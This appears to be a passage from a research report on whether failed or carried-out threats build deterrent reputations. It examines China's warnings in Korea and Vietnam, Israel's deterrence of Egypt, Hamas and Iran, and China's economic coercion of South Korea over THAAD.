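Some State Department officials urged caution. The Office of Chinese Affairs wrote on 3 October that nobody could safely treat the warning as a bluff. U. Alexis Johnson, a diplomat in the department, thought it probably was one, but he suggested sending only South Korean troops north, which would have met Zhou's condition as Washington understood it. Ovodenko finds that officials grew more worried about China throughout September and early October, and came to think a Chinese attack more likely, but never likely enough to make holding back seem the better choice.

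### What China gained by fighting

Because Washington had expected China to give way, fighting could add to China's reputation, as it can in the chain-store model. China's response was also hard to fake. When the party leadership met on 4 October, most of those present opposed war, pointing out that the People's Republic was only a year old, decades of fighting had damaged the economy, and the army had poor weapons and no control of the air or the sea. China still went to war with a nuclear power. Walton describes enormous Chinese losses, including one of Mao's sons, and notes that the Chinese never drove the Americans off the peninsula. They did save North Korea. An American president now had reason to think that China would carry out such a threat (a higher p) and that this would hurt the United States more than expected (a higher c).

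However, China had fought in Korea when a hostile army was approaching its border, close to its main industrial region, and was about to destroy a neighbouring communist state. The precedent was therefore strongest for a ground invasion of another communist neighbour, and was a poor guide to how China would respond to air strikes.

### Warnings that did not stop the bombing

Like Korea, Vietnam was divided. A communist North and a South that the United States armed and advised against a communist insurgency met at the 17th parallel. *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War* (1965), by the CIA analyst Arthur Cohen, examines Chinese statements about the war line by line. In early 1964, American newspapers were reporting that Washington was discussing air strikes on the North. An article in a North Vietnamese journal had claimed in January that an invader would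 have to cope with China too. The Chinese reprinted the article without that passage.

China's warnings became bolder in the summer. On 6 July Chen Yi, now foreign minister, wrote that the Chinese people could not be expected to look on with folded arms at "any aggression" against North Vietnam. By the end of the month the Chinese had dropped the word "any". Cohen thinks they had realised that it committed them to act even after an air raid. He also observed that they never said what they would do instead of looking on. In late July Chen told an Austrian journalist that China would intervene if the Americans carried the war to the North. Cohen believes he meant a ground attack, though Chen's words were broad enough to cover bombing.

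American aircraft bombed North Vietnam on 5 August, after reported clashes with its boats in the Gulf of Tonkin. Beijing declared that the North Vietnamese had gained the right to fight and other countries the right to assist them, but it did not say that China would fight. A Chinese vice-premier privately told a Pakistani official that China would recoup its losses through diplomacy. In November a North Vietnamese official complained to a Westerner that the Soviets had done nothing and the Chinese had only talked. Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow in January 1965 that China would fight only if the United States attacked China. The Americans bombed the North again in February and began a sustained campaign in March.

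Cohen judged a warning by how precisely a government committed itself to military action and how far it closed off its own retreat, not by fierce adjectives or analogies with earlier wars. China's 1964 warnings were weak by both standards, perhaps partly because Beijing was also addressing its allies. Radchenko explains in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split* that China and the Soviet Union each needed to be seen as a credible ally as they competed to lead the communist world. That gave Beijing a motive to sound fierce even when it did not intend to fight.

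The Chinese also invoked Korea themselves, though not very skilfully. On 13 February 1965 the government asked whether the Americans wanted the lesson of that war repeated in Indochina. A month later it announced that the United States had already embarked on a "Korean-type war", but still did not threaten to intervene. Cohen thought this made the comparison less frightening, because China was staying out of a war it had already likened to Korea.

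### A narrower limit, with troops behind it

In the spring of 1965 Beijing in effect accepted that it could not stop the bombing and made a ground invasion of the North its limit. Cohen reports that Zhou described this limit to the Burmese leader Ne Win on 3 and 4 April. In mid-April Zhou told Prince Sihanouk of Cambodia that China would send no troops to North Vietnam as long as American and South Vietnamese forces stayed below the 17th parallel. Cohen inferred from this and other statements that Chinese ground forces would enter the fighting only if the Americans moved large forces across the parallel and the North Vietnamese could not cope and asked for help.

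Beijing named the new limit while the Americans could still cross it, and Chen Yi had at least hinted at it before the first air strikes, so this differs from the moving of goal posts that Ward Wilson complains about, despite the resemblance. Cohen objected instead that China had been most explicit about what was least likely to happen. A government risks little by promising to fight in a situation it does not expect to arise.

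Beijing was also worried about its own territory and sent Washington separate messages about it. On 2 April, in Karachi, Zhou spoke to Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was about to visit the United States. Ayub was a natural choice because he had already briefed the American ambassador on his own trip to China, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Pakistan to the Department of State* shows. In the Wilson Center's *Discussion between Zhou Enlai, Nguyen Van Hieu and Nguyen Thi Binh* (1965), Zhou recalled giving Ayub four sentences to pass on: China would never start a war against the United States, China meant what it said, China was prepared, and a war, once begun, would have no boundaries.

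President Johnson then postponed Ayub's visit, so Beijing tried another route. On 31 May Chen Yi gave much the same message to Donald Hopson, the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing, and the British passed it to Washington in early June. In this version, Chen said plainly that American bombing of China would mean war.

The messages combined a threat with an assurance that China would not attack first. The Chinese had already offered a more practical assurance in February, when the foreign ministry took a French news agency correspondent to the Vietnamese border to see that no army was gathering there. He then told American officials. Cohen thought this would discourage a pre-emptive strike on southern China, but the Americans could also infer from it that they could go on bombing North Vietnam without meeting the Chinese army. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* describes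 the outcome as a tacit understanding between two governments that both feared a war. If so, both held back, which for China meant tolerating the bombing.

China backed its warnings over Vietnam with troops, sending anti-aircraft gunners, railway troops and engineers into the North from June 1965. Shao and Zhang note that several historians count hundreds of thousands of air defence and logistics troops. The usual Chinese figure is about 320,000 over the whole deployment, with up to 170,000 present at once in 1967. Roughly 150,000 served in anti-aircraft units, and the others mostly built and repaired railways, roads, airfields and coastal defences. The Chinese troops fired on American aircraft, and more than a thousand of the soldiers died. The Americans knew they were there, whereas in October 1950 China had kept its army hidden. An invasion of the North would probably have meant fighting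 Chinese soldiers from the start, so Beijing would have found it harder to stay out. Cohen finished his study on 9 June 1965, as the first of these units were arriving, so his low opinion of China's warnings could not take the deployment into account.

### Korea in Johnson's decisions

Johnson had China's intervention in Korea in mind as he escalated the war in Vietnam. On 22 July 1965, while deciding whether to send a much larger army to South Vietnam, he asked his military chiefs whether this would bring China into the war. When the army chief of staff said he did not think so, Johnson replied that MacArthur hadn't thought so either. In April 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for up to 200,000 more men. Johnson asked at what point the enemy would call for volunteers, the term China had used for its troops in Korea. He also kept American aircraft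 out of a strip of North Vietnam along the Chinese border for most of the bombing campaign.

There is little sign that Johnson himself wanted to invade the North. His stated aim was to preserve South Vietnam, and Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, opposed extending the ground war. But some of his generals did want to invade. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Westmoreland considered a limited landing just north of the demilitarised zone between the two Vietnams, and Westmoreland raised the idea again in early 1968. Johnson did not approve it. There was therefore a later move that China's warnings could have deterred, though it was smaller than the conquest of North Vietnam. Johnson himself connected his caution with Korea, but this does not prove that he would have approved the landing if he had not had Korea in mind.

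Yuen Foong Khong makes the fullest case for the connection in *Analogies at War* (1992). He argues that the comparison with Korea shaped how Johnson's advisers saw their options. Those who saw Vietnam as another Korea concluded that the North was an aggressor, that the United States had to resist it and could succeed, and that China would enter the war if the United States went too far. Khong argues that this is why Johnson rejected both withdrawal and an all-out attack, and chose gradual bombing and a ground war confined to the South. A general wish to contain communism would also have allowed harsher options.

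Officials may have used the Korean analogy to justify what they had already decided. Against this, Khong points out that they talked about Korea in private as well as in public, and that they kept making the comparison when George Ball, the under-secretary of state, argued that Vietnam was different. This answer is only partly convincing, because officials also have to persuade one another in private.

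### Other reasons not to invade

China might have deterred a US invasion of North Vietnam even if it had never fought in Korea. It shared a border with North Vietnam, had a very large army, and tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964. Some political scientists hold that past conduct does not affect credibility, and they would expect Washington to have considered these facts rather than China's intervention in Korea in 1950.

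American officials knew in 1950 that China bordered Korea and had 210,000 soldiers nearby. They had also received a more explicit warning than any Beijing gave before the air strikes on North Vietnam in 1964, but they still sent troops across the 38th parallel. This suggests that China's size and nearness were not enough by themselves to deter an American advance. The comparison is far from perfect, because in 1950 the Americans were winning and an advance promised to end the war. In 1965 they were trying to save a failing ally, and invading North Vietnam would have added a second war to the one they were already fighting.

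Johnson had other reasons for caution. The Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam, its ships used the port of Haiphong, and it could respond elsewhere, for example in Berlin. Invading the North would also have needed far more men and money, and Johnson did not want to call up the reserves or put his social programmes at risk. These pressures alone might have kept him from invading, but they explain less well why he worried about Chinese volunteers in particular.

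### Did Washington overrate the danger?

Walton agrees that fear of another Korea restrained the Americans, but he thinks it misled them. In 1950 an American army in Korea could have threatened Beijing and China's industrial centre, while the regions next to Vietnam contained little that the Chinese leadership valued as highly. The Soviet Union had been China's ally in 1950, but by the time of the Vietnam War it was becoming an enemy. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, had caused a famine that killed tens of millions. The army now consisted mostly of conscripts who had never been in battle, and in June 1965 it abolished ranks. Its supply routes into Vietnam were poor and open to American bombing. From late 1966 the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his own party and officials, caused such disorder that Walton doubts China could have undertaken any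 large operation in Vietnam. He concludes that China would probably have intervened only in what it saw as self-defence, and that even then the United States could have achieved its aims.

Walton's own evidence gives Johnson more excuse for his caution than Walton's argument suggests. Walton accepts that there was a "substantial possibility" of China entering the war if the Americans acted energetically against North Vietnam, and that Johnson's advisers were essentially right to expect Chinese leaders to see an invasion of the North as a possible threat to China. He also regards 1962 to 1965 as the period when China could most easily have intervened. His best evidence of Chinese weakness is the Cultural Revolution, which began after Johnson had decided how to fight the war. China's reluctance to intervene also offers little reassurance, because Mao had been reluctant in October 1950, when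 he twice told Stalin that he would not send troops to Korea, and he sent them within weeks.

According to HistoryNet, General Vo Nguyen Giap told his subordinates to avoid provoking even a limited American invasion, because North Vietnam would have to fight it alone and would probably lose what it had gained in the South. Giap's fear is a good reason to think that an invasion would have harmed his side, but it is much weaker evidence of what Mao would have done once American troops were moving towards the Chinese border.

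If Walton is right about China's weakness, however, he strengthens the case that China's reputation mattered. The less China could do in Vietnam in the 1960s, the more its power to deter must have come from what Americans remembered about Korea.

### Korea or the warnings of 1964?

People who cite this episode as proof that a failed threat can deter later often argue that China's warnings over Vietnam were credible because it had carried out its threat in Korea. This is probably at least partly true. Washington dismissed the warning of 1950, suffered heavy losses when China intervened, and took the same danger seriously fifteen years later. President Johnson himself referred to MacArthur's mistake. But Johnson also had Soviet and domestic reasons for caution, so nobody can say how much difference Korea made, or whether he would have approved a landing in North Vietnam without that experience.

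The second claim, that the failed warnings of 1964 themselves deterred anything, has much less support. China did not fight when the Americans bombed North Vietnam, so Washington had reason to think it would tolerate more bombing, and more bombing followed. Beijing stated its real limit, the 17th parallel, most clearly in the spring of 1965, and it sent troops to North Vietnam only after that. One could argue that the air strikes helped the Americans find this limit, since Beijing let them pass and then insisted on the parallel, but the threats of 1965 were new and had new forces behind them. The second claim needs evidence that an American official ruled out an invasion because of what Beijing had said before August 1964. But when Johnson explained his worries about China, he talked about MacArthur and the volunteers in Korea.

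## Israel's threats to Egypt and to Hamas, 1955 to 2023

Israel and Egypt fought five wars between 1948 and 1973, then made peace in 1979. The political scientist Elli Lieberman argues in a 1995 McNair Paper that the wars produced the peace. In his view, Egypt attacked when its leaders doubted Israel's strength or will, and each defeat removed a doubt until they gave up on force. Short-term failures of deterrence may therefore be necessary for long-term success. This report treats Israel as the defender because it issued the threats, although it also struck first in 1956 and 1967.

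| Israel's action | What Egypt did next |
|---|---|
| Reprisal raids, 1955–56 | Kept up the border raids and the blockade |
| Invasion of Sinai in 1956, then withdrawal | Did not attack for eleven years |
| Victory in June 1967, after which Israel kept Sinai | Began shelling after two and a half months |
| Shelling of Egyptian refineries, October 1967 | Held back for about a year |
| Raid deep inside Egypt, autumn 1968 | Held back for about four months |
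| Air campaign, 1969–70 | Accepted a ceasefire, then attacked after three years |
| Counter-offensive, October 1973 | Signed interim agreements, then a peace treaty in 1979 |

### The eleven quiet years

In the early 1950s Egypt blocked Israeli shipping and Israel suffered repeated raids across the border. Israel threatened war and struck back, most heavily in February 1955, when its troops attacked an Egyptian army base in Gaza. The raid humiliated Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, but did not stop him. Nasser thought the two armies were about equal, so he took the reprisals for a bluff, according to Lieberman's *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* (2025), an article for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies. The reprisals may even have made matters worse, since Nasser said the Gaza raid drove him to look for weapons, and later that year he bought a large quantity from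 the Soviet bloc.

In October 1956 Israel invaded Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula between the Suez Canal and the Israeli border, in alliance with Britain and France. It withdrew the next year under American pressure. Egypt then left Israel alone until 1967, though its president, Nasser, had strong reasons to act. He claimed to lead the Arab world, and his rivals accused him of doing nothing. Lieberman cites the political scientist Malcolm Kerr's view that, at a 1964 summit of Arab leaders, the shame of not helping Syria or Jordan would have been almost worse for Nasser than a military defeat. But Nasser said publicly that it was no shame to admit "we cannot today use force".

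This is better evidence than most claims of deterrence have, because it shows that Nasser wanted to make a later move and held back. He was competing for prestige, so he had little reason to invent his own weakness. It is less clear that he had learned of that weakness in 1956. Egyptians could blame that defeat on Britain and France. United Nations troops stood between the two armies from 1957, and from 1962 a large part of Nasser's army was fighting in Yemen. Lieberman also cites a recording in which Nasser tells the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi and others that the Arabs lacked the strength to confront Israel. But Gaddafi took power in September 1969 and Nasser died a year later, so the recording is better evidence about the wars that followed 1967 than about these eleven years.

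Lieberman counts a crisis in 1960 as a further success. Egypt moved its army into Sinai, Israel mobilised, and Egypt withdrew. However, Egypt had acted after an Israeli raid on Syria, so Nasser could believe that he had deterred Israel. In May 1967 he sent the army into Sinai again, expelled the UN troops and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June. Lieberman attributes the breakdown partly to a power struggle between Nasser and the head of the army, Abdel Hakim Amer. In *Author's Response to H-Diplo* (2014), a reply to a review of his book, he argues that Israel had deterred Nasser but not Amer. If so, a reputation that restrains a country's leader may still fail to prevent war when someone else can push the country into it.

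### Attacking despite a credible threat

In June 1967 Israel defeated the armies of three Arab states in six days. Despite this clear demonstration of strength, Egypt was shelling Israeli positions along the Suez Canal by September. It sank an Israeli destroyer in October, resumed heavy shelling a year later, and began the War of Attrition in March 1969.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein think that leaders under enough political pressure will attack even when the threat against them is credible. Egypt could neither accept the loss of Sinai nor win a general war. In Stein's account of 1969, which Lieberman summarizes and disputes in his 1995 paper, Egypt's leaders resorted to wishful thinking. They expected to inflict so many casualties that Israel would give way, yet they expected only a limited response. Their plan later called for troops to cross the canal and retake part of Sinai,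 which would have started the kind of mobile war they knew they would lose. Egyptian, Israeli, American and Soviet intelligence all agreed that Egypt was the weaker side.

If Lebow and Stein are right, Israel could not have solved the problem by making its threats more convincing. A leader who badly needs to act will find reasons to think the threat does not apply to his plan. Another humiliating defeat may also add to the pressure that made him attack. In the earlier formula, *h*, the loss from holding back, was already very large for Egypt, and each reprisal could increase it. Lebow and Stein found only three cases in ninety years in which a threat to protect another country stopped an attack during a crisis, and they called such successes "uncommon, partial, and tenuous". Their count does not apply directly to Israel, which was defending itself rather than an ally, but their psychological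 argument does.

Lieberman replies that Egypt was under constant pressure but attacked only after its forces had improved. By September 1967 the Soviet Union had replaced enough of Egypt's lost weapons for Egypt to resist another Israeli advance. By September 1968 the army had regained its prewar strength. The War of Attrition began after 300 newly trained pilots returned from the Soviet Union. Lieberman also doubts that Nasser took the plan's final stages seriously, because in April 1969 Nasser was still telling his government to prepare only for limited crossings.

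This timing is good evidence that Egypt's leaders paid attention to the military balance. But it also suggests that Israel's victories delayed each attack only until Egypt had replaced its losses. The pressure may also not have been constant, since each month of occupation may have been harder to accept than the last.

### The wrong kind of reputation

Lieberman thinks Israel's victory in 1967 did not deter Egypt because it proved only that Israel could win a short war of movement. Egypt could still doubt that Israel would accept a steady loss of soldiers to hold territory it meant to trade for peace, while the Egyptians were fighting for their own soil. The journalist Mohamed Heikal, who was close to Nasser, predicted that Israel would ask for a ceasefire after 10,000 casualties. Israel lost 738 dead on all fronts in the war that followed, and even this led to protests. Nasser remarked that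 a country whose newspapers printed photographs of the previous day's casualties could not win a long war.

Egypt also had less reason to fear escalation than before. Khalidi explains in *The War of Attrition* that a weaker side that starts a war of attrition has to keep its opponent from using its full strength. Lieberman argues that Egypt could benefit from Israeli escalation, because a threat to the Egyptian government might bring in the Soviet Union and frighten the Americans into making Israel withdraw. Israel escalated anyway, and by December 1969 it had destroyed Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles and the Egyptian air force had stopped flying. When Israel began bombing deep inside Egypt the next month, Nasser went to Moscow and threatened to resign unless the Soviets sent forces.

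Egypt accepted a ceasefire in August 1970, then broke its terms by moving anti-aircraft missiles up to the Suez Canal. Israel let this pass because it wanted to preserve the ceasefire and was worried about the Soviet response. Three years later those missiles protected the Egyptian army as it crossed the canal. Lieberman concludes that reputations are specific to a situation, so a defender that has proved its resolve in one kind of fight may still be challenged in another.

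### Counting crises or counting rivalries

Lebow and Stein study crises, which begin only after someone has issued a challenge. Their evidence therefore includes little from the years between 1956 and 1967, and the wars of 1967, 1969 and 1973 look like failures of deterrence. Lieberman studies the whole rivalry from 1948, and so counts the quiet years as strong evidence that Israel's threats worked and treats the wars as lessons for Egypt.

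Researchers usually say that a threat succeeds when the challenger backs down in a particular crisis. Lieberman instead counts deterrence as a final success when the challenger accepts that it cannot get what it wants by force, even if it still wants it. Under his definition, a later attack can be an intermediate success for deterrence if the challenger had to plan around the defender's strengths.

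Studies of single crises are open to the selection effect that Fearon described, but the result of Lieberman's method depends on when the observation ends. An observer of Egypt and Israel would have reported that deterrence was succeeding in 1966, failing in October 1973 and succeeding again in 1979. Each rivalry also has only one final outcome, which may have many causes. In *Review Essay (No. 20)*, James Russell (2014) objects that deterrence fails for many reasons and that researchers need to show which matter most. He also doubts how far findings from two Middle Eastern rivalries can be generalised. Lieberman replied that a chapter on India and Pakistan, which his publisher had no room for, supported many of his findings.

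The attack of October 1973 is a good test of the idea of intermediate success. Anwar Sadat had succeeded Nasser, and Egypt's numerical advantage in forces was the largest of the rivalry. According to Lieberman, Sadat and his generals still rejected a rapid advance because of what happened in 1967, and another war of attrition because of what happened in 1970. They decided to cross the canal and hold a limited area. Meek, in *The Illusion of Defeat*, also describes it as a war for limited objectives. Egypt wanted to reconquer Sinai but gave up that move at least partly because of earlier defeats. The more modest plan still led to a war that killed more than 2,500 Israelis, over three times as many as died in the War of Attrition.

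Egypt's own empty threats contributed to the surprise. In The Cairo Review's *Miscalculations and Legacies*, the American diplomat Henry Kissinger recalls that Washington did not take Sadat very seriously, because he kept making terrible threats and never carried them out. As Sartori's theory would predict, Sadat's reputation for bluffing made his threats useless for starting negotiations, but it helped him once he had decided to attack.

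### Why Egypt made peace

Lieberman thinks Egypt turned to diplomacy because Israel had defeated every military strategy it tried. There are at least three other explanations, and the simplest is that Egypt got Sinai back. Israel agreed in the 1979 treaty to return all of it and completed the withdrawal in 1982. A state that has recovered its territory has much less reason to attack, regardless of how strong it thinks its neighbour's army is.

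This explanation also fits the earlier years. Egypt held Sinai during both long periods of peace, from 1957 to 1967 and since 1982. While Israel occupied it, the longest lull in the fighting before 1973 was about three years. Lieberman partly accepts this. He writes that Israel's victory in 1956 brought stability because Israel then withdrew, but that its greater victory in 1967 did not, because Israel stayed. He advises defenders to know when to stop. With this amendment, his theory requires a defender both to win and to give the challenger something to lose. We cannot tell from the history of Egypt and Israel how much each contributed.

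The second explanation is American mediation. Kissinger negotiated the first Israeli withdrawals in 1974 and 1975, and President Jimmy Carter brought the two sides together at Camp David in 1978. The United States also gave both governments substantial aid, which they would have risked losing by fighting again.

Third, Egypt partly succeeded in 1973. A week after the 1967 war, Israel had offered to return Sinai if Egypt signed a peace treaty and kept the peninsula demilitarised. Lieberman (1995) explains that Egypt could not accept, because accepting right after a humiliating defeat would have looked like surrender. In 1973 its army crossed the canal and overran the Israeli defences there. Israel recovered and surrounded part of that army, but Sadat could now negotiate without appearing to beg. Israel also learned from the war. Quandt (2023) notes that its prime minister, Golda Meir, had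 refused to consider a political alternative before the war, but by the end of the decade Israel had agreed to give up the whole peninsula.

None of this rules out Lieberman's explanation. If Egypt's generals had thought they could retake Sinai by force, Sadat might not have needed the Americans. But Egypt recovered all of Sinai through war and diplomacy, so another government might have concluded that attacking Israel worked. It is also hard to say what further attack Israel was deterring after 1982. Lieberman points out that Egypt stayed out of the fighting in Gaza in 2012, although some members of its government considered giving Hamas military support, and he attributes this to memories of past wars. The treaty and American aid would explain Egypt's restraint equally well. The best support for his thesis comes from the years before 1967, when Nasser clearly wanted to act and said that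 he could not.

### Cumulative deterrence

Israel later tried to get the same result against Hamas without fighting a full war. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement committed to replacing Israel with a Palestinian state, took control of the Gaza Strip in 2007. Israel relied on a strategy that Doron Almog, a retired Israeli general, had called *cumulative deterrence* in 2004. The defender answers each attack by striking the attacker's weapons, buildings and commanders, while its own defences stop most attacks from succeeding. No single round has to be decisive, because the attacker is supposed to learn gradually that its attacks bring losses and achieve little.

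Supporters of this approach did not expect every attack to stop. Amir Lupovici's *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack* (2024) quotes Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of research in Israeli military intelligence, as saying that deterrence "is not zero or one". This view is reasonable, since a threat that partly succeeds might lead an organisation to attack less often or stop sooner. But it also meant that Israeli officials could treat a new round of rockets as a temporary lapse, and the end of the round as proof that deterrence was back.

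Israel fought major rounds against Hamas in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. Lupovici reports that Hamas greatly increased the number and range of its rockets in each of the first three. Hamas could expect air strikes from almost any Israeli government, so it learned little from further strikes about how far Israel would go, as with the early fights in the chain-store model. The limit on how often a threat can fail did not help Israel either, because Hamas was willing to attack even when it expected punishment.

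Hamas also gained from the rounds of fighting. It used them to demand open border crossings, larger fishing zones and money to pay officials, and it presented its losses as sacrifices in a long struggle. It could therefore accept Israeli punishment as an expected part of pursuing its aims. Iron Dome, Israel's system for shooting down rockets, intercepted about 90 per cent of those it engaged in 2021. This saved many lives, but in Lieberman's view it also made the fighting bearable enough for Israel to put off more drastic action.

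Some evidence suggests that Hamas responded to threats. According to Lieberman, it agreed to stop suicide bombings after Israel killed its founder, Ahmed Yassin, in 2004, and in return Israel stopped killing Hamas leaders. That arrangement included an assurance as well as a threat. Later rounds of fighting usually ended in a ceasefire that neither side expected to last.

In May 2023 Hamas stayed out of fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu attributed this to the blow Hamas had suffered in 2021. A few days before 7 October his national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said that Israel had deterred Hamas for the next 15 years. Captured documents show that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, had been writing about a "great plan" for an attack since at least January, so the restraint that Netanyahu took for deterrence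 was at least partly preparation. On 7 October Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages.

### What did Hamas expect?

Lieberman argues in his 2025 article that Hamas attacked because it expected another limited round of fighting. He calls the pattern before the attack an *attrition trap*. Israel punished Hamas repeatedly but showed each time that it would not risk the casualties of a major ground invasion, so Hamas could keep fighting the kind of war that suited it. He thinks Israel should have defeated Hamas on the ground, at least in part of Gaza, and then withdrawn. He compares this with Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the capture of Israeli soldiers if he had known it would lead to such a war, and the border stayed largely quiet for 17 years.

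Some of Lieberman's evidence is weaker than it looks. Israel sent thousands of ground troops into Gaza in 2014 to destroy tunnels, and more than 60 Israeli soldiers died, yet he writes that it used no ground troops that year. He could still argue that the operation was too limited, but then it is not clear how large an invasion would have been enough. He also quotes Mousa Abu Marzouk, a senior Hamas political leader based outside Gaza, who said in 2025, after the territory had been devastated, that there would have been no attack if Hamas had expected what followed. Someone in his position may well regret the attack without knowing what its planners had expected.

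Lupovici thinks Hamas expected a massive response. It had built an enormous network of tunnels, stocked them with food for months and prepared ambushes for Israeli troops. The Israeli journalist Nadav Eyal reports that captured documents show Hamas had foreseen an invasion and planned to hold hostages underground. Hamas may even have wanted the invasion, expecting pictures of dead civilians to turn foreign opinion against Israel. In that case, a more credible threat to invade would have made the attack more attractive.

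Lupovici puts more weight on what Hamas thought it would lose by waiting. Israel was close to establishing relations with Saudi Arabia, and Sinwar and his colleagues feared that the Arab world would then abandon the Palestinian cause, perhaps for generations. They also believed that Israel's new government might change the arrangements at the Temple Mount, a site in Jerusalem holy to Muslims and Jews. Lebow and Stein describe Egypt's leaders in 1969 in a similar way, as willing to take a terrible risk rather than accept their situation. Lupovici also thinks Israel's bitter internal dispute over its courts may have made its threats less credible.

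The preparations strongly support Lupovici's argument, because Hamas made them before the attack and at great expense. Lieberman himself describes many of the same tunnels and plans. But Hamas could have foreseen an invasion and still misjudged how long it would last, or assumed that Hezbollah and Iran would join the war on a large scale. If so, it underestimated *c*, the loss from a fight, more than *p*, the chance of one. An earlier ground war might have corrected that mistake, though it would not have made waiting more acceptable to Hamas.

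Lupovici also argues that Israel trusted deterrence for so long, despite its frequent failures, because deterring enemies had become part of how Israel saw itself. In his view, its leaders therefore took quiet as success and violence as a sign that they needed to use more force. They also felt free to pursue agreements with Arab states without settling anything with the Palestinians. In 2014 two Israeli researchers, Yossi Baidatz and Dima Adamsky, had already warned that a period of quiet may have other causes, so one has to prove that force produced it.

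Lieberman predicts that the war after 7 October will finally deter Hamas, if Israel maintains its reputation. Even a long period of quiet would not prove that deterrence had worked. As Lupovici points out, an organisation that has lost most of its fighters and weapons may hold back because it cannot attack, and resume its attacks once it can.

### Israel and Iran since 2024

The same problem arises between two states, Israel and Iran, which have each threatened the other and carried out their threats. Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, after an Israeli strike on its consulate in Damascus, and Israel replied with a small strike. Iran fired nearly 200 missiles that October, Israel hit back harder, and in June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day war. Limited retaliation did not end the exchanges, though it may have kept the early ones small. Lieberman, in *Beyond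 the Escalation Trap*, an undated blog post about the war with Iran, sees another attrition trap, in which Iran keeps fighting because it expects the war to stay within bounds. The political scientist Robert Pape thinks that punishment rarely forces an opponent to give in, and that escalation makes it harder for the punisher to stop. Lieberman proposes threatening the Iranian government's survival, for instance by preparing to blockade the Strait of Hormuz. But a government that expects its enemies to try to overthrow it whatever it does has little reason to hold back, so the threat would work only with a credible assurance that restraint would spare Iran's leaders.

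## China's punishment of South Korea over a missile defence system, 2016 to 2017

In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced that American forces would install THAAD, a missile defence system, in South Korea. China, which had warned against the deployment, punished South Korea economically for more than a year, but the system stayed. In October 2017 South Korea's foreign minister ruled out three further steps that China also opposed. In this case China is the defender and South Korea is the challenger, and both governments publicly named the possible later moves before anyone had taken them.

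### What China objected to

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) destroys incoming ballistic missiles by hitting them with interceptors that carry no warhead. South Korea and the United States said they wanted it only to defend against North Korea, but China objected to its powerful radar. According to Ernst (2023), Chinese analysts believed the radar would let the United States detect launches of Chinese long-range missiles early. China had few such missiles and had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it worried that it might not be able to strike back after an attack.

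Stangarone (2017), in *Why China Lost Its Battle with South Korea Over THAAD*, doubts that the radar was the main issue. While watching for North Korean missiles, the radar can see only a limited part of China, and THAAD could not shoot down Chinese missiles on their way to America. He thinks Beijing was more afraid that South Korea would later join a missile defence system shared with the United States and Japan, and eventually a three-way alliance. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China and Northeast Asia* (2019) also traces the objection to a fear of encirclement. If this is right, China cared about the later moves from the start, although its early warnings were about THAAD itself.

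### Warnings that Seoul discounted

According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?*, South Korea was still telling Beijing in March 2015 that there had been no request from Washington, no consultation and no decision about the THAAD missile defence system. President Park Geun-hye wanted good relations with China and attended a military parade in Beijing that year. She changed course after North Korea's fourth nuclear test, in January 2016. When formal talks with Washington began, the Chinese ambassador suggested that deploying THAAD could "destroy" South Korea's relations with China. The allies announced on 8 July that they would deploy it.

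Ministers in Seoul expected little retaliation, much as Washington had expected China to stay out of Korea in 1950. The deputy prime minister thought that China, as a member of the World Trade Organization, would find it difficult to punish a political decision with economic measures. The prime minister thought the two economies depended on each other too much for that.

Yet South Korea had given way to Chinese economic pressure before. Shortly before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, South Korea restricted imports of Chinese garlic worth 15 million dollars. China threatened to ban South Korean mobile phones and polyethylene, which would have cost South Korea 500 million dollars in exports, and South Korea backed down within six weeks. South Korean ministers in 2016 evidently thought that China's membership meant this experience no longer applied. A defender's record may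 do little to deter a challenger that believes the rules have since changed.

### The retaliation

China got round the rules by never announcing sanctions. It blamed the disruption on public anger, while officials gave companies verbal instructions. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* describes the effects industry by industry. From August 2016, Korean singers and actors began disappearing from Chinese concerts and television. Tourism officials told travel agencies to cancel all group tours to South Korea after 15 March 2017 or risk fines and the loss of their licences. The number of Chinese visitors fell by almost half that year.

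Lotte, the South Korean conglomerate that gave up a golf course for the THAAD site, suffered more visibly than any other company. By August 2017 Chinese officials had closed 74 of its 112 supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged breaches of fire safety rules. Lotte closed 13 others itself and announced in 2018 that it would leave the Chinese supermarket business.

Estimates of Lotte's losses range from about 1.7 to 2.2 billion dollars. For tourism, Stangarone estimated losses of 7.3 billion by September 2017, while the Hyundai Research Institute put the revenue lost across the economy at 15.6 billion. Other losses are harder to attribute to the dispute. Hyundai and Kia sold over 30 per cent fewer cars in China in 2017, but they had already been losing customers to cheaper local models.

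China spared the goods that its own factories needed. South Korea's semiconductor exports to China more than doubled in value between 2016 and 2017, and its total exports to China rose by almost 15 per cent. China also kept its South Korean government bonds, although selling them could have done serious damage.

The punishment cost China little, so by the "costly to fake" principle it is weak evidence of resolve. Stangarone thinks China failed largely because it was unwilling to pay any real economic price. However, a defender can easily repeat such a punishment, so South Korea had good reason to expect it again (a higher *p*). But South Korea had also learned that its economy as a whole could bear it.

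### The battery stays

Once the allies had decided to deploy THAAD, China was trying to reverse that decision, which is compellence. It got an unusually good opportunity in May 2017, when Moon Jae-in, who had opposed THAAD, became president after Park's impeachment. But North Korea kept testing missiles, and after its nuclear test on 3 September Moon sped up the deployment of the remaining launchers, according to ISDP's *THAAD on the Korean Peninsula* (2017). The full battery was in place by the autumn.

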